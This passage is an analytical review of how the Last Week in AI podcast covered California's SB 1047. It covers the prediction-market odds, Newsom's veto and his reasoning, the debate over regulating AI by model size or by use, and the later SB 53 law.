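Harris then looked up the odds on Polymarket, a prediction market, where bets implied a roughly 38 percent chance that Newsom would sign the bill. Harris suggested that lobbying by large technology companies and Y Combinator might partly explain those odds. He was surprised by the uncertainty, since the governor and the legislature were both Democratic, but he gave no probability of his own.

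Kurenkov responded by softening his forecast. He still thought the bill was likely to pass "on party lines", but said it was "not quite that simple" because Newsom had promoted AI's economic potential and would not want to anger an industry that mattered so much to California. He ended by calling the outcome "very much still up in the air", though he never said he expected a veto.

His second argument was much better than his first. Democrats hold large majorities in California's legislature, so nearly every bill that reaches a Democratic governor has Democratic support, whether he signs or vetoes it. Democrats were also visibly split on this bill. Pluribus News reported that on the day of the Appropriations Committee vote, eight Democratic members of Congress from California sent Newsom a letter saying they would support a veto if the Assembly passed the bill in its existing form. Besides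 Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, had also spoken against it.

Newsom's own statements and actions also suggested that he might oppose the bill. Pluribus News noted that he had already signalled he was wary of rules that might discourage AI investment, and that 35 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California. KQED reported that he had signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia in August and started a pilot programme in February that used AI for tax advice. It also reported signs that industry pressure might prevail against Wiener's bill. All of this was public when the hosts recorded #182 in early September.

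Kurenkov told listeners that Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. ABC News mentioned that Newsom could also let it become law without his signature. A market on whether he would sign might not count that outcome, so its 38 percent was, strictly, a lower bound on the bill's chances of becoming law.

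## How did the show report the veto, and was its forecast right?

Kurenkov reported the veto in Last Week in AI's *#185* (2024), with Gavin Purcell standing in for Harris. Purcell mentioned a Tesla event due that Thursday, 10 October, so they probably recorded the episode eight to ten days after Newsom's decision.

On the show, Kurenkov called the veto "the end of the SB 1047 saga". He said the bill would have required safety testing of large AI systems before release and let the state's Attorney General sue companies. He also described the bill as the first big attempt in the United States to regulate frontier models.

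He found the veto "not entirely surprising" and added, "I think we did see this coming". That overstated the show's foresight, because in #182 he first expected Newsom to sign the bill and ended by calling the outcome open.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

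Newsom also wanted more evidence. He accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing, but said the law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was developing on national security risks, and to his own administration's study of AI threats to critical infrastructure.

Newsom conceded a good deal to Wiener in his veto message. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating national security risks, which put him at odds with OpenAI.

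According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained on X that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. But the two criticisms are compatible. If how a model is used matters more than its size, a size threshold will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

Kurenkov explained Newsom's complaint about use well. He said it raised one of the main questions in the debate, whether governments should regulate a model by its size, with requirements during development, or by what happens when people deploy it. He left out Newsom's warning about small models and his agreement that California needed rules before a catastrophe, so listeners could have taken Newsom for a firmer opponent of regulation than he claimed to be.

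Kurenkov also didn't mention that Newsom had recruited a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" for AI. According to TechRepublic, the group included Fei-Fei Li, whose article the hosts had discussed in #178. The omission turned out to be important because the group's work shaped the next bill.

### Should the law look at a model's size or its use?

Suppose a hospital uses a small model, trained for $200,000, to recommend drug doses in intensive care, and an insurance company uses a very large one, trained for $300 million, to reword routine emails. The two approaches treat these systems in nearly opposite ways.

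| | Small model recommending drug doses | Very large model rewording emails |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No duties, because the model is far below the threshold | Full duties for the model's developer, none for the insurer |
| A law based on use | Strict duties, because a mistake could kill a patient | Few duties or none |

The law based on use looks more sensible here, but SB 1047 was not meant to prevent dosing errors, which medical regulation and negligence law already address. Newsom's remark about "basic functions" was also misleading, because the bill placed its safety duties on the model's developer. The insurer would not have had to write a safety plan to use the model for rewording emails.

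The best reply for the bill's side is that the model that rewords the insurer's emails may also be able to help someone attack a power grid. It acquires that ability in training, before anyone has chosen a use for it. A law based on use works well for hospitals, which know it applies to them and can follow it, but criminals won't disclose how they plan to use a model. A thief could also steal the model before the developer deployed it, which is why SB 1047's security duties began before training.

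Later events support this reply. In episode *#241* of Last Week in AI, from 2026, a host discussed frontier models that companies were holding back. The host said that, for security and safety reasons, "you can't justify just rolling these out immediately". A company that holds a model back is judging what the model can do, regardless of how customers intend to use it.

The weakness in the reply is that training cost is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Newsom was right that a cheap, specialised model could be dangerous, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. But that was more a reason to add rules for such models than to drop the rules for large ones. A law based on how models are used would also be hard to apply to a small model for designing pathogens if the person running it kept it secret.

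Kurenkov compared Newsom's position to the EU's AI Act, which he called "much more application focused". Most of the Act is, but it also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The EU had therefore combined rules for applications with rules for models, and Newsom could have asked for the same.

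Purcell objected that the EU's rules had kept people there from using products such as OpenAI's Advanced Voice, and Kurenkov agreed that there was a big trade-off.

### Purcell's view

Purcell asked whether Harris had been for the bill. Kurenkov replied with his impression of the consensus among "safety people", who he said saw the bill as a good early step and tended to like safety requirements for models above a certain size. This probably described Harris too, who had defended the bill's purpose at length in August, but Kurenkov didn't say so or give his own opinion of the bill.

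Purcell, who said he was no policy expert, was torn. He worried that many of those voting on the bill didn't understand AI and might simply want to stop it. He had also read that China was combining its training centres to build very large models, and he thought a possible geopolitical race made it hard to put up barriers to AI training in the US.

But he didn't want "bad actors" misusing these systems, and he feared that a disaster would provoke a backlash so strong that nobody could develop anything. He said he partly understood Newsom's decision but felt that "there needs to be some version of this in the world".

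His doubt about legislators is reasonable but doesn't count against this bill in particular. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous month, and the same legislators had voted on those.

The worry about China is more serious, but SB 1047 set no limit on the size of a training run. Its testing and audit rules could have delayed American developers. Its security rules would have made their models harder to steal, which would help in a race with China, but it's hard to say whether that would have outweighed the delays.

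Purcell's fear of a backlash is an argument for passing a moderate law early. It fits Wiener's argument to TechCrunch, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*: "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." Purcell's conclusion was also close to Newsom's stated position, since both wanted some law of this kind but had doubts about this one.

### Harris's comment in November

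Harris also missed the next episode, Last Week in AI's *#186* (2024), and Jon Krohn filled in again. Harris returned in Last Week in AI's *#187* (2024), released on 28 October. The episode notes list policy stories about Anthropic's updated safety policy, the company's tests for sabotage by AI models, and OpenAI's data centres, but nothing about SB 1047.

He did comment a week later, in Last Week in AI's *#188* (2024), recorded on 5 November, when the hosts discussed a blog post in which Anthropic urged governments to regulate AI within 18 months. Kurenkov said Anthropic wanted targeted rules, unlike SB 1047, which some people had accused of being broad regulation.

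Harris disagreed with that description of the bill. He said that as a startup founder he was not generally a fan of technology regulation, but that SB 1047 was, "not at first, but eventually", "extremely carefully scoped to catastrophic risk". He said there were "some interesting questions" about what Newsom and Pelosi had been thinking when they pushed to kill it. This answered Purcell's question more clearly than Kurenkov had been able to four weeks earlier.

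Harris was mostly right about the bill's scope, and his "not at first" fits his August complaint about unrelated provisions. He exaggerated a little when he said the bill had come to focus on weapons of mass destruction, because its list of critical harms included others. More importantly, he didn't answer Newsom's objection that the bill applied to the wrong models, which could be true even if the bill covered only a narrow set of harms.

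Harris raised a danger that supports the case against regulating AI only by how it is used. He said the leading AI companies openly planned to build automated AI researchers, which he considered extremely dangerous. He was also intrigued that Anthropic wrote so little in its post about losing control of AI. If a company loses control of a model it is using for its own research, the harm could begin before any customer has deployed the model.

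The episode also complicated Purcell's point about China. The hosts discussed reports that Chinese researchers had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama models for military use, and Harris argued that by publishing its models, Meta was setting a minimum level of capability for China's AI industry. Kurenkov thought Harris was too dismissive of Meta's other reasons for publishing them, but agreed that this was a real drawback. If Harris was right, a law that made American companies more careful about publishing powerful models might have slowed China down.

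Like Purcell, Harris called the fear of a backlash "a very valid concern", but he was more pessimistic and thought a disaster and an overreaction would probably happen anyway, given how capable open models already were.

### The forecast and SB 53

At the end of the veto segment in #185, Kurenkov said of the legislature's next session, "I would not be surprised if we saw another iteration of this bill". His forecast was right. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

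This forecast was not difficult. Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with the legislature on the subject, Wiener was still in the Senate, and Kurenkov predicted only that somebody would introduce another version. He didn't say whether it would pass, whether Newsom would sign it or how much weaker it would be.

SB 53 counts as another version of SB 1047. Besides Wiener, two of SB 1047's backers, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also backed SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

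The experts Newsom had recruited published their final report in June 2025. Wiener then changed SB 53 to follow their recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. The new law kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules but dropped most of its direct controls on models.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
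| Reports of serious safety incidents | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute, the public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

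Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* identified the release ban and the shutdown controls as the main losses. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that earlier proposals included outside audits. The fine for a first serious violation involving a $100 million model also fell by 90 percent, to $1 million. The new law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so that fine is at most 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

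The weaker bill, SB 53, did better in the Assembly, where it got 59 votes to SB 1047's 48. The Senate votes were similar, at 29 to 8 for SB 53's final text, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and 30 to 9 for SB 1047.

SB 53 also casts some doubt on the reason Kurenkov emphasised for the veto. Newsom had objected to regulating models by size regardless of their use, but SB 53 does that too. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and its duties are the same whether or not a hospital or an insurer uses the model. When Newsom signed it, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow.

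Newsom may have changed his mind after reading the experts' report. Or he could reasonably have thought that a crude threshold does less damage when the law mostly requires companies to publish documents. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation helped write SB 1047, blamed the veto on industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. Whichever explanation is right, the burden on developers probably mattered more to Newsom than whether the law regulated models by size or by use.

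*Last Week in AI* covered SB 53 both before and after Newsom signed it. Kurenkov recorded episode *#221* (2025) with guest co-host Michelle Lee on 19 September, while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. *LWiAI Podcast #222* (2025), recorded on 3 October with Krohn as co-host, spent about six minutes on the signing, slightly longer than the show had spent on the veto. Harris was absent again.

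In Last Week in AI's *#222* (2025), a host, probably Kurenkov, called SB 53 "the successor to SB 1047" and "a very significant milestone in regulation", according to machine-generated excerpts. That was a reasonable description of the country's first law on frontier AI safety, but it doesn't address how much safety the state gave up to get the law signed.
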